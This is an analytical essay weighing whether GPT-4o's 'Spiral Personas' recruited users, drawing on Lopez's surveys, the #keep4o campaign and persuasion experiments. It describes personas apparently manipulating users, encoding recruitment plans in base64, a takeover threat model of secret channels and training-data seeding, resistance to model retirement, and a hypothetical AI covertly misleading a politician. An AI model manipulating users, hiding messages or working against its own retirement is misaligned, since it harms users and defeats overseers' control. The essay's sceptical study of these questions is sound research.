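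Another pair of personas switched to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits that free online tools can decode. Corrupted passages and bad spelling suggest that the models were encoding the text themselves. Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what they were passing on. The messages she decoded begin with ground rules, including a ban on lethal force and a duty to protect children and "memory". A later message, which CivAI quotes, sets a posting schedule for X, Reddit and Medium. Under the heading "Recruitment", it lists roles such as "Glyph Seeder" and a first task for newcomers, which is to paste a prompt into several AI systems and report back.

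This is a written plan to recruit people, in a form that the people copying it could not read. However, one of the two personas belonged to a user who was also spreading seeds with explicit instructions for manipulating others. In her second post, *How AI Manipulates* (October 2025), Lopez writes that she found no such seeds from any other pair and that this user may have had a large part in devising them. The most sinister material in the survey may therefore reflect one person's interests. Lopez doesn't report that anyone took up the roles, and base64 would be an odd choice for keeping the plan secret.

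### When the surge began

Lopez found almost nothing like this sequence before January 2025, then a few cases, then a sudden rise at the start of April. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, so something must have changed after almost a year of use. The flattering update came in late April, too late to have started the rise. A feature that let ChatGPT refer to past chats arrived on 10 April, and users said it had contributed, but it also came slightly too late. Lopez therefore attributes the rise to a 27 March update to GPT-4o.

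Her dates come from users' posts, and the surge may have started earlier, because someone may talk to a chatbot for weeks before posting about it. If she is right about the March update, a change in the model triggered the surge, since people interested in mysticism were already using ChatGPT. But an update could have made the model more mystical, more flattering or more willing to stay in character without giving it any goal that recruiting users would serve.

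### Friend, parasite or foe

Lopez offers three readings of the phenomenon, which she doesn't regard as mutually exclusive.

If the personas are friends, they want the company, continuity and rights they say they want. She takes this possibility seriously because a model trained to predict what people write may learn to represent a writer's goals and feelings in detail. A persona might then ask for help for much the same reasons as a person who believed they were trapped in a chatbot.

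If the personas are parasites, they feed the user's false beliefs in ways that also produce more personas. Lopez distinguishes agentic parasites, which perpetuate themselves deliberately, from emergent ones, which are patterns of text and behaviour that happen to perpetuate themselves, often with help from a user who hoped to awaken something and wants to show it off.

If the personas are foes, they are making a first, clumsy attempt at a takeover. On this view, they can't take over themselves, so they try to make it easier for a successor by gathering followers, testing secret channels, putting their ideas into training data and resisting the retirement of particular models. Lopez found documents about replacing human civilisation, but she describes the attempts so far as very silly.

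An agentic parasite and a foe are both recruiters, but an emergent parasite is not, because nothing aims at the result. A friend would also be a recruiter if it had the goals it professed, so whether the personas recruited anyone is a separate question from whether they meant well.

In September 2025, Lopez thought the behaviour was mostly emergent parasitism, carried out by human-like personas that were not usually malicious. But when a commenter asked whether the personas were "trying" to perpetuate themselves, she answered that there was room for doubt, but that she was increasingly convinced the word applied. A month later she argued that people must seriously consider whether GPT-4o had, in some circumstances, an explicit goal of manipulating its user.

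### One user in July 2025

A transcript prompted this shift. Users rarely publish the conversations in which a persona first appears. *How AI Manipulates* describes the only one Lopez had found that both seems to start at the beginning and shows the chatbot doing more than flattering the user. The user had a free account, so the model was very likely GPT-4o.

On 1 July 2025 the user pasted in a seed, and ChatGPT began to reply "from a deeper layer". He asked it to guess personal things about him, and it answered like a fortune-teller, with statements that fit many people. It then turned a childhood memory into a myth. Over a long series of emotional stories, it led him to see himself as someone with neglected strengths who ought to act in the world. He immediately asked it what he should do.

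He then published code, posted a video in which he "activated" Microsoft's Copilot with a seed, and started a fundraising page, which raised nothing. He promoted all of this on Reddit or LinkedIn. Later he complained that other people had stolen his rituals and that the rituals worked for them but not for him. Lopez thinks he was close to realising that none of it was real, and that ChatGPT made up a story to prevent this.

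She argues that a model merely playing a mystic would have offered comfort and healing. This model kept pushing the user to become more active, although he had not asked for advice or therapy. An agent confined to a chat window can affect the world only through its user, so a more active user would be useful to it.

One commenter asked to see the user's side of the conversation and, after Lopez posted the opening, concluded that role play could explain all of it. In the commenter's account, ChatGPT was reluctant at first to take on a character, the request for guesses pushed it towards playing a psychic, and it added details because the user kept asking for more. Lopez mostly accepted this account of how the persona formed, but replied that once the user took the character seriously, the chatbot did too, and that "Imitating agency in real life is just being agentic".

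Lopez is right that a goal can begin as part of a role. An actor who takes a wallet while playing a thief has still taken it. But if the user had lost interest in mysticism and asked for a detective story, a role-playing model would have dropped the awakening and written the story, whereas a recruiter would have returned to the seeds. The user never makes such a request in the transcript, so we can't use this test to tell which the model was.

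### Would a flatterer get people to work?

Lopez's most general argument is based on the effort users made. Of her 115 cases, 35 (about 30%) had a project such as an online community, a website, or code or manifestos on the software-sharing site GitHub. She points out that it is hard to get anyone to do anything, and that these people's earlier posts gave no sign that they were inclined to start such a project. A chatbot that was a "mere sycophant" could more easily have told them they were already doing enough. If such a chatbot had encouraged projects, she argues, they would have been about all sorts of subjects, but they kept being about Spiralism.

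The figure of 30% is the weakest part of the argument. Lopez concedes that she was more likely to come across people promoting a project. If she was five times as likely to notice a user with a project as one without, the true share would be 8%, and if she was ten times as likely, about 4%. Even that would be a share only of people who were already posting on behalf of their AI, since she chose her cases that way, and the sample excludes anyone who had the same conversations and told nobody.

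The figure also lacks a baseline. Nobody has counted how many people who take up a new religion or a conspiracy theory go on to open a forum about it. The most useful comparison would be with chatbot users whose delusions have nothing to do with AI. They also work hard, as Allan Brooks did on his mathematics. If they start projects as often as the Spiral users do, the effort shows how strongly people act on a belief that a chatbot has confirmed, but not who benefits from it.

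How much effort the projects took is also uncertain. Opening a Reddit forum takes a few minutes and no technical skill. A chatbot can write a manifesto in seconds and most of the code for a website soon after. Lopez acknowledges this but argues that the user still had to get the site working, buy a domain name and find hosting. Her argument applies only to websites, and she doesn't report how many of the 35 projects were websites. Many of the forums attracted little activity, and Lopez describes some with about ten subscribers where only the founder ever posted.

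She used posting histories to judge what users were inclined to do, but those histories were often sparse. She estimates that about 30% of the accounts were new, and others had long been dormant. She also observes that many users wanted to bring out an "emergent" persona and then show it to others. A post or a website about the persona is an obvious next step for such users.

A flatterer might well encourage it, because telling someone that they have a mission is more flattering than telling them that they are doing enough. ChatGPT also tends to end its replies with an offer, such as to expand a text or turn it into a pamphlet. The user only has to say "yes" each time, so a model with no plan could take someone from a striking idea to a published manifesto in a few evenings. Daniel, the surveyor, got his website by accepting such offers.

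The similarity in subject matter is harder to explain, though Lopez's method exaggerates it. She counted people who fitted the Spiral pattern and looked for them largely in forums about AI sentience, so she would not have recorded Brooks or anyone else with an unrelated project. Still, a good number of people with different backgrounds published similar texts about spirals and recursion. Chatbots agreeing with what users already thought can't explain this, because few of them can have had those ideas beforehand.

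### Where the seed leaves the argument

Some users got the ideas from a prompt. The July conversation began with a seed prompt that Lopez traced to a community around Robert Grant, though the user might have written it himself and shared it there. Grant had launched a customised version of ChatGPT called "The Architect" a month before the conversation. One commenter pointed out that Grant teaches sacred geometry and also talks about spirals. The commenter thought that people had designed prompts to bring out a wise sage, and that the best prompts had spread without the AI needing any agency of its own.

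Lopez answered that the seed is only 24 words long, "which means the AI has the agentic behavior inside it already". But even a prompt too short to contain the hundreds of replies that followed can select a character, and a model trained on thousands of stories about oracles and awakened machines can supply the rest. Another commenter noted that this seed imitates a technical access screen and describes the model as an "entity". That is substantial direction for such a short prompt.

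Readers who tried to repeat the result had mixed success. One reader found that an older version of GPT-4o practically ignored the seed. A later version sounded like a therapist on the first attempt. On the second, with the randomness setting turned up, it seemed to be attempting something like hypnosis. Lopez tried the seed on GPT-5 with memory switched off and got a similar persona, though it was more careful to present itself as a story. She said she didn't yet know how to show convincingly that it was acting as an agent.

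She has also changed her account of how common seeds were. In September 2025 she wrote that users had often started with a seed in the few transcripts she had found. By March 2026, according to CivAI, she was writing that the behaviour usually appeared spontaneously, and that GPT-4o would start espousing Spiralism without a seed or much encouragement. If so, the ideas were already in the model, and seeds were only one way to bring them out. She published no figures or transcripts with the later statement, and users' reports that an AI awoke by itself are poor evidence, because people forget what they typed and may not mention a prompt they copied.

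### Helping a being in need

Another objection is that the users' hard work needs no special explanation. The commenter nostalgebraist asked what the users themselves believed. If they thought they had met a sentient being in distress, then they were posting its messages as humanitarian aid. That might be misguided, but nostalgebraist would do the same for such a being. Describing these people only as carriers of an infectious text is like describing Christians without mentioning that they believe Christianity is true.

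Lopez replied that the users' motives don't settle what the personas are. An ant infected with a parasitic fungus might feel happy and eager to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite. She agreed that most users acted out of altruism and curiosity, but she thought many were also driven by an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had "seeded and reinforced". Other commenters doubted that the AI had seeded it, since people who fall into such states have often felt overlooked and exceptional beforehand.

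Altruism does not rule out recruitment, because charities recruit volunteers by telling them about people in need. But the objection does show that we can't infer manipulation from users' hard work. Someone who believes that a friend will vanish when a chat window closes needs no persuading to save a description of that friend. We still have to explain how the user came to believe this, but flattery combined with a chatbot's claims to be conscious may be enough. Lopez herself wrote in October, under *How AI Manipulates*, that the typical case probably didn't require much manipulation.

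### The four questions

The projects serve something beyond the user's approval. A seed posted for strangers or a campaign for AI rights gains the chatbot nothing in the current conversation, and both could help personas survive. Of the four questions that separate drift from recruitment, this one supports Lopez's case most clearly, but text that people like to copy would spread in the same way even if no model were trying to spread it.

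The personas also arrived at similar themes with different users, which Lopez thinks may be the strongest evidence of agency. She suggests that the themes arose independently because some users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts and assumed that someone had stolen them. Yet she also says that it is hard to tell whether themes arose independently or were copied, and she could not determine whether the personas shared an ideology or only a set of favourite words. Some personas opposed Spiralism or claimed to be sovereign, and she thought these were following their users. If the model had a goal of its own, that goal should not have depended on whether the user agreed with it.

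The spirals that conversations ended in seem to have come from the chatbot more often than from the user. It is harder to tell who suggested the projects, because public posts seldom show this. One commenter, who went through an episode lasting from April to late June 2025, remembers influence in both directions. The chatbot kept offering to turn its text into a pamphlet. But he told it to condense itself into a short "personality sigil", because full transcripts took up too much room, and the sigil became a spore when he used it to start new chats.

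There is the least evidence on whether the personas changed their methods when one failed. Some pairs opened their own forums after moderators removed their posts, and users campaigned successfully for GPT-4o's return after OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, but people could have thought of either step without a chatbot's help. In the July transcript, ChatGPT did produce a new story when the user's faith wavered, but he had just asked, in effect, why the magic wasn't working for him, and he wanted an answer that let him keep believing in it.

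CivAI quotes a user who had believed for six months that his ChatGPT might be conscious, until a newer Claude model began to question ChatGPT's claims. When he asked ChatGPT whether any of it had been real, it dropped the whole story and said it had been trying to please him. Lopez warns that this confession was probably sycophantic too and can't be taken as a true account of the model's motives. But a persona that was trying to recruit him would have had good reason to try to keep him instead of confessing.

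Researchers could apply Ward and colleagues' test for intention to a Spiral Persona. Before it asks for anything, they would tell it that its seed is already on a hundred websites and its description is safely stored, then check whether it still asks the user to post and save things. Nobody has published such a test, although GPT-5 still responded to the seeds when Lopez tried them.

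## Can these cases be explained without an aim?

Agreement alone doesn't explain why so many Spiral Personas wrote about the same themes, why users passed the personas' texts on to strangers, or why thousands of people campaigned publicly to save GPT-4o. A model with a goal could have caused all three, but so could a mixture of more ordinary causes. Models may favour certain themes whatever the user brings up, the texts may spread because people like to copy them, and users may have campaigned because they were attached to the chatbot.

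### Themes that models favour

GPT-4o would play Rasputin's ghost for a user who really wanted it to, but one LessWrong commenter noticed that it favored some delusions over others. It kept returning to certain themes, such as recursion, and symbols, such as triangles. When users saw the same ideas in new chats and in other people's posts, some concluded that they had discovered something real inside the model.

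In May 2025 Anthropic reported a similar tendency in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes its tests of the two models. Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025) quotes the card on a "consistent gravitation" towards consciousness, existential questions and mysticism in long interactions. IFLScience's *The Spiritual Bliss Attractor* reports that when copies of Claude talked to each other, most conversations had moved to cosmic unity or collective consciousness by the thirtieth turn, often with Sanskrit, emoji or stretches of empty space. One message that CivAI reprints gives thanks "in one spiral" between two rows of spiral emoji. Lopez believes Anthropic had seen the same phenomenon she had. If so, an interest in spirals can appear without a user to please or recruit, because no person took part in these conversations.

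Anthropic called the result an attractor state, a condition that a system tends towards from many starting points, as a ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, Jake Eaton described the conversations as a kind of feedback loop. Each reply continues the text before it, so one mystical message makes another more likely, and a partner that readily agrees seldom changes the subject.

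A small calculation with invented numbers shows how far this can go. Suppose that at each turn an ordinary conversation has a 3% chance of becoming mystical, while a mystical one has a 1% chance of becoming ordinary again. The probability that a conversation is mystical after n turns is then

0.75 × (1 − 0.96ⁿ),

or 25% after 10 turns, 53% after 30 and nearly 75% in a very long conversation. Most long conversations therefore end up in the same place, although nothing in the calculation looks ahead or compares one outcome with another. If a user insists on discussing a tax return, the conversation becomes ordinary and the chance of its turning mystical again is still 3% per turn. A model that was pursuing mysticism would respond to the tax return by looking for a way back.

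OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces one such habit to its source. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. While training a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose for ChatGPT, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. At those rates, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit beyond that personality. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward. The training process explains the habit without assuming that the models wanted people to believe in goblins.

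No comparable account exists for the spirals in Lopez's work. She wrote in March 2026 that she had found no explanation she considered plausible. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* guesses that vaguely spiritual prose is common in the text models learn from and that some users respond to it very strongly. Training for approval or engagement would easily teach a model to produce such prose when a conversation was already heading that way. It could also teach a model to steer susceptible users towards it, though less easily. The commenter thinks GPT-4o could not have changed people over months until they became susceptible, because training would have had to reward results across many conversations. Steering susceptible users would already exploit them for approval, so only the first habit, producing such prose when the conversation is already heading there, involves no aim.

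Favoured themes explain what the personas wrote better than they explain their users' projects. The Claude conversations tended to end in gratitude and silence, and produced no petitions or websites. A Spiral Persona, however, was talking to a person, who could believe its claims to be conscious and decide to act on them. A theme can therefore lead to action without the model aiming for it, but only if the user supplies the motive.

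### Texts that people copy

Once users began to share seeds and manifestos, the most popular versions could spread like chain letters. Raymond Douglas developed this idea in *Persona Parasitology*, published in early 2026, by asking what parasite biology would predict about Spiral Personas. Three parasitologists read the essay and found it broadly sensible from their field's perspective.

Douglas argues that the persona is a symptom of a replicating pattern of information, much as a cough is a symptom of a virus. The pattern can exist in both models and people. A persona may sincerely want peace and companionship while the pattern behind it spreads at users' expense. The pattern may even spread better when its persona expresses distress than when it seems content, because people want to help a being that suffers. A persona's kindness, even if real, therefore doesn't show that the pattern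 is harmless.

How much harm a parasite does depends partly on how it spreads. A parasite that takes a lot from its host may gain in the short term, but it loses if the host dies before passing it on. Douglas applies this trade-off to four ways a persona's pattern could spread.

| Route | What the pattern needs from the user | Harm that the route can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| A long relationship with one user | To keep coming back for months | Low, and the relationship may benefit both sides |
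| Posts that win over other users | To stay well enough to post | Higher, though visibly unwell people make poor advocates |
| Text that enters future training data | To upload the text once | Highest |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing, once people no longer carry the messages | No pressure to spare people |

None of these routes requires planning. A model trained on web pages that include Spiral manifestos may learn their pattern, whether or not anyone wrote them for that purpose. A persona that makes its user post constantly should also be more harmful, on average, than one that keeps a private relationship going.

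Douglas makes four predictions:

1. Personas that spread by different routes will become distinct in how they behave and whom they attract. If they still look much alike in late 2026, that is evidence against strong selection.
2. Behaviour that helps a pattern survive, such as asking for continuity, campaigning for AI rights and spreading seeds, will persist, while decoration such as spirals and alchemical symbols will change.
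3. If developers suppress the personas, subtler ones that avoid detection will appear, perhaps within months.
4. Harm will split into many very mild cases and some severe ones, with fewer in between. Douglas is particularly unsure about this.

### How the predictions have fared

The evidence by December 2026 is thin, but some of it goes against the forecast that personas would diversify and change their symbols. In May 2026 a blogger wrote in *The AI parasitism* (2026) of being a textbook case, and reported matching a list of signs that included fractal structures, alchemical glyphs and frequent talk of recursion and resonance. These symbols and themes had hardly changed more than a year after the surge of April 2025. However, this is one person's self-diagnosis against an existing list, and people with a new kind of persona would be less likely to recognise themselves in it.

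A lack of change would also be stronger evidence against strong selection than against weak selection. Suppose people copy a text once every two weeks, or about 20 times between the end of February and early December 2026. A variant that starts with 1% of all copies would reach only 6% if it gained 10% on its rivals each round, but 97% if it gained 50%. Douglas warns that a year may be too short if the number of affected users remains small.

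As for suppression, OpenAI took the most drastic step available when it withdrew GPT-4o. CivAI reports that about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about spirals since August 2025. The commenter who wrote about spiritual prose said that new cases had apparently stopped forming in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone. The commenter concluded that the behaviour came from that model's training, not from a personality that could move between models. That conclusion is too strong, because personas did move to Claude, Gemini and others, but they seem to have spread poorly without the model that started most of them.

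Douglas had also allowed for a decline after GPT-4o, since developers replace models every few months and many patterns might die out. Researchers read public posts, which would not show a persona that had learned to avoid detection or the quiet, harmless relationships described in the forecast about harm. These predictions are therefore hard to refute, and the decline counts only moderately against them.

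### Where selection stops being blind

Another commenter objected that language models don't evolve as living things do. Developers produce them by training, and copies of a model contain no errors for selection to act on. This is true of models but not of prompts, which people shorten, translate and embellish before passing them on.

Unlike viruses, chatbots can also revise their own messages deliberately. Lopez writes in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* that users and their personas tested seeds before spreading them. If a persona rewrote its seed because the old version no longer worked, selection would not fully explain the change, and the rewriting might be goal-directed. Douglas says he is very unsure, but he expects copying by many people to matter more than one chatbot's reasoning, much as traditional cooks arrived at safe ways to prepare food without knowing why they worked. If chatbots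 began to evade detection, he would look at whether their methods seemed to come from reasoning or merely from many attempts, with the successful ones being kept.

Explaining these cases by selection also requires explaining why people copy one text rather than another. In the comments on Lopez's post, one reader argued that the successful variants would claim to be sentient and to deserve rights whether or not this was true. nostalgebraist replied that such an analysis predicts nothing unless it explains how a text affects its readers. Without that explanation, calling a seed "fit" means only that people copied it. The altruism that nostalgebraist saw in the users is probably part of why they copied the texts.

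If Lopez is right that GPT-4o took up Spiralism without a seed, copying can't be the original source of the shared themes either. Douglas suggests in a footnote that prions are a better comparison. These misfolded proteins, which cause some brain diseases, can arise spontaneously and then convert other proteins to their shape. Similarly, GPT-4o's tendencies could have produced the first Spiral texts, and copying could have spread the ones people found most moving.

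### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The largest collective action on behalf of a chatbot had little to do with spirals. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch. Within hours, users were posting petitions and testimonials, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying users.

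The dispute intensified again in late September, when the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of the user's choice. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to adapt their work and preferred its warmth, but that newer models now had more personality and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

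That could still mean about 100,000 people, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. A week before the retirement, a podcast host told guest Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. Some users tried to build their own versions, using the access that software developers still had and GPT-4o itself as a teacher. OpenAI retired the model on schedule.

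### What the campaigners wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X from the first wave of protest, between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical help, and 6% did both. Some users grieved for a particular character, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

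The way the withdrawal was handled seems to have turned grief into protest. Of the 31 posts that described the change in coercive terms such as "forced", 52% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that made little or no mention of lost choice, though 31 posts are too few for a firm estimate. The campaign was also less broad than the number of posts suggests. The full set came from 381 accounts, and the ten busiest wrote 28% of it.

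Wu covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and includes 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts. Activity peaked around the final retirement. An OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, classified the posts. Wu has so far checked its classifications of users' reasons, but not of their demands.

| What the post demanded | Share of posts with a clear demand |
|---|---|
| That OpenAI explain itself and take responsibility | 46.3% |
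| That OpenAI restore or keep GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| Respect for the rights or welfare of people or AI | 12.2% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use of the model | 3.5% |

Few posts called for the model to be preserved permanently or for OpenAI to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let anyone run it. A model trying to survive would have gained most from these demands. The most common demand was that OpenAI account for its decisions, which is what one would expect from aggrieved customers. But many posts called for continued access, which would have helped both the model and its users, so the demands don't rule out the model's influence on the posts.

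The Spiral users wrote spores so that a persona could move to another company's model. Lai found few stories of moving among #keep4o campaigners, because they thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. Wu likewise classified only 2.3% of posts as mainly about alternatives. The two groups probably overlapped, but evidence that Spiral Personas recruited their users wouldn't automatically apply to #keep4o.

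People have mourned and protested over software before. In 2023 users of Replika, a companion app, felt grief and betrayal when the company removed erotic role play, and some likened the change to their companion's death. Users of social networks have organised hashtag campaigns and blackouts over changes to feeds and features, though nobody thinks the feeds encouraged them to. The GPT-4o campaign also needed very few people. The 6,270 accounts amount to fewer than one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users, although they leave out everyone who protested elsewhere.

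### Did GPT-4o help to save itself?

The August campaign achieved what a model trying to preserve itself would have wanted. Lopez writes in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* that she first thought GPT-4o had found such a successful tactic by luck, but was "not so sure it was luck anymore". She repeated the suspicion in March 2026. She warned that even if it was luck, future models would know that the tactic works.

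The best evidence for GPT-4o's involvement comes from a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon. He received many private messages asking for the model's return, and CivAI quotes his remark that many were "clearly written by 4o". *AI Craziness* reports that some advocates repeatedly posted the model's output word for word, but judges that most advocates were not under its influence. Both accounts rely on impressions of style from people who know the model well, and neither includes a count. Lai and Wu can't provide one because they classified the posts by what they said, not by who wrote them, and Lai did not filter out automated accounts.

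Even a reliable count would show only that GPT-4o wrote the words. People who use a chatbot for most of their writing would naturally use it for a petition. A flattering model would encourage them, suggest whom to contact and make the letter more moving, as it would for any cause. It might do the same for a user who wanted to save a rival company's chatbot. If GPT-4o had encouraged users much more strongly when they wanted to save it than when they wanted to save a rival, that would be evidence of something more than flattery.

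The timing of the first campaign also limits what GPT-4o could have done. Most users lost access to it on the day the protest began. Unless they could reach it some other way, any encouragement must have come before most of them knew that OpenAI would withdraw it. The model had finished its training by then, so news of the decision could have reached it only through a user or a web search. But in early 2026, people had two weeks to discuss the coming retirement with GPT-4o. Those conversations would show whether the user or the model first proposed a protest.

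A model can be hard to shut down without planning any of this. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model trained to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, and that the attachment itself is therefore a safety problem. The paper interprets the campaign as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost abilities. If companies keep the models that people love and retire the rest, models that inspire devotion will last longer, even if no model or company intends it.

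Many campaigners reject the idea that anyone manipulated them. One user quoted in *AI Craziness* called it dehumanising to describe them as mind-controlled, and said they were pushing back against a paternalistic company. In about 13% of the posts with a demand in Wu's sample, users objected to this kind of stigma. Severely depressed people also told roon, who had found the messages "hair raising", that talking to a chatbot, nearly always GPT-4o, kept them from something worse. He thought this was probably good for them, unless it replaced something better in the long run.

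Such testimony is good evidence of what users valued but weaker evidence of how they came to value it. If a chatbot had shaped someone's beliefs over months, that person would also feel that the beliefs were their own. But users who missed a warm companion had an obvious reason to protest, and Lopez doesn't show that GPT-4o gave them another reason.

### What each explanation covers

| Fact | Favoured themes | Copied texts | Users' attachment |
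|---|---|---|---|
| Different users' personas wrote about spirals and recursion | Yes | Only where a text had reached the user | No |
| Users passed on seeds and manifestos | No | Explains which ones spread, not why people shared them | Yes, if they believed the persona was real |
| Users campaigned for GPT-4o | No | Slogans and petitions could spread this way | Yes |
| Spiral posting declined after August 2025 | Yes, if GPT-4o favoured the theme most | Not easily, since texts can move to other models | Only if users lost interest without GPT-4o |

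Together these causes explain most of what plain agreement doesn't. They explain less well the cases where a chatbot reportedly proposed something that helped a persona last. Lopez thinks personas often suggested the move to another company's model themselves. ChatGPT often ends replies with an offer, which might explain one such suggestion, especially if the user had just worried aloud about losing the persona. It would not explain why a chatbot would try a different argument later if the user refused, but the public posts Lopez collected can't show whether that ever happened.

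## What abilities would recruitment take, and do current models have them?

A model with its own goal would still need considerable skill to recruit anyone. It would have to choose suitable people, get them to act against their own interests, and keep the same goal across conversations. It would also have to keep them healthy enough to be useful, hide its goal, and give them tasks whose results it could check. A chatbot that drifts into delusion with a user does part of each of these things without having a goal.

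Helen, an invented user, has talked to a chatbot every evening since her divorce. She edits a newsletter with 3,000 local readers. Suppose the model behind the chatbot has the goal of defeating a bill that would make companies monitor chatbots more closely.

### Choosing people who are susceptible and useful

Drift can happen without the chatbot selecting anyone, because the people most likely to spiral, such as lonely people, already tend to talk to it for longer. A chatbot that recruited users would also look for people with an audience, skill or position it could use. The people most likely to spiral may be less useful to it, since someone who talks mostly to a chatbot may have few other people to influence. Helen is valuable to a recruiter because she is attached to the chatbot and still has readers.

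Suppose one user in a hundred is susceptible, one in a hundred is useful, and the two traits are unrelated. One user in 10,000 would then have both traits, which is 80,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT in 2025. A model that couldn't recognise these users would have to approach 9,999 unsuitable people for each suitable one, and any of those people might complain.

Williams and colleagues showed that training can teach a model to recognise susceptible users if the cues are clear enough. The evidence about usefulness comes from a gift shop run by an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with tools such as a browser and a payment card. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests such agents, put one called Luna, running on Anthropic's Claude, in charge of the shop in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*, Luna advertised for staff, turned down applicants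 who had studied computer science or physics because they had no retail experience, and offered jobs to about half of the people it interviewed.

Those applicants described their work experience because they wanted a job. A chatbot would have to work out from ordinary conversation who Helen could reach, though she might well tell it about the newsletter herself. It may not need to know her personality in detail. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports that in an earlier set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a model's persuasiveness depended more on how many facts it offered than on tailoring its replies to the individual. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model can identify people who are both susceptible and useful when they haven't applied for anything.

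### From belief to costly action

Beliefs can lead people to take risky actions without anyone directing them to, as when Østergaard's patient contacted politicians. To recruit Helen, a chatbot would have to choose an action and get her to take it when she otherwise wouldn't.

The largest test of whether chatbots can get people to act is *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which studied 14,779 adults in Britain. Some talked with a model that tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group talked about something neutral. The conversations took seven minutes on average. People counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed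 by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

The persuasive model had much less effect on how hard people worked. Participants could raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked with the model made only 2.3 more clicks. That difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty.

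Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act also turned out to be different skills. Across 15 combinations of models and instructions, the effect on support for a petition was almost unrelated to the effect on signing it (a correlation of 0.05). Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight approaches for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A recruiter would therefore do better to find someone who already dislikes the bill, such as Helen if she has been complaining about surveillance for months, than to convert one of its supporters.

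*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled people over 18,978 conversations. On British policy questions, the models moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human messages, so it seems to come from how much information a model can supply. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a model raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

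These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the conversation no longer detectably affected a new decision about giving.

Google DeepMind's tests in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* come closer to recruitment because the researchers gave the model, Gemini 3 Pro, a covert goal. Participants either talked with the model or read cards slanted the same way, about public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They could then act, for instance by signing a petition or staking a bonus on the investment. Participants didn't know that the campaign groups and products were invented. The model did better than the cards on two of the six actions, getting people to say they would sign a petition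 and to invest their bonus. It got no more donations than the cards, and neither health action changed significantly.

| Experiments | People | Effect on opinions | Effect on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | 14,779 | Small but significant rise in support for the petition | 12.8 and 19.7 points more people signed |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, human experts | 6,923 | 12.9 points at first, 1.9 points months later | 21.3 pence more of each £1 given, with no detectable effect months later |
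| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | 10,101 | Changes on all three subjects, though not under every instruction | More than the cards on two of six staged actions |

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the goal, paid people to take part and asked for very little. People made the largest recorded sacrifices during delusional spirals that lasted weeks, and nobody has shown that the models in those conversations had a goal. The experiments measured something close to getting Helen to print one article, but nothing like getting her to campaign for months while her job suffered, which researchers could not ethically try.

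### How far persuasion could go

Sceptics think extreme persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat for now, or an easy route for a misaligned model. The experiments partly support them, since the effects on opinions mostly wore off and paid participants are a captive audience. But recruitment may not require extreme persuasion. Someone who already half agrees with the model only has to be moved to act, and that is where the petition experiments had their largest effects.

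*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a persuasive AI would gain influence through earned trust and control of information, rather than by making a pitch like a salesman. In its example, a politician's AI has given him excellent advice for a long time, then tells him that a trusted adviser is undermining him. A think tank's report, a remark from his chief of staff and emails from voters all seem to confirm this, but they trace back to the same AI. When he asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives him the weakest arguments available. Its earlier surprising claims were true, so he has no particular reason to check this one more carefully. The essay predicts that such a system could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", though not to believe that 1 + 1 = 3.

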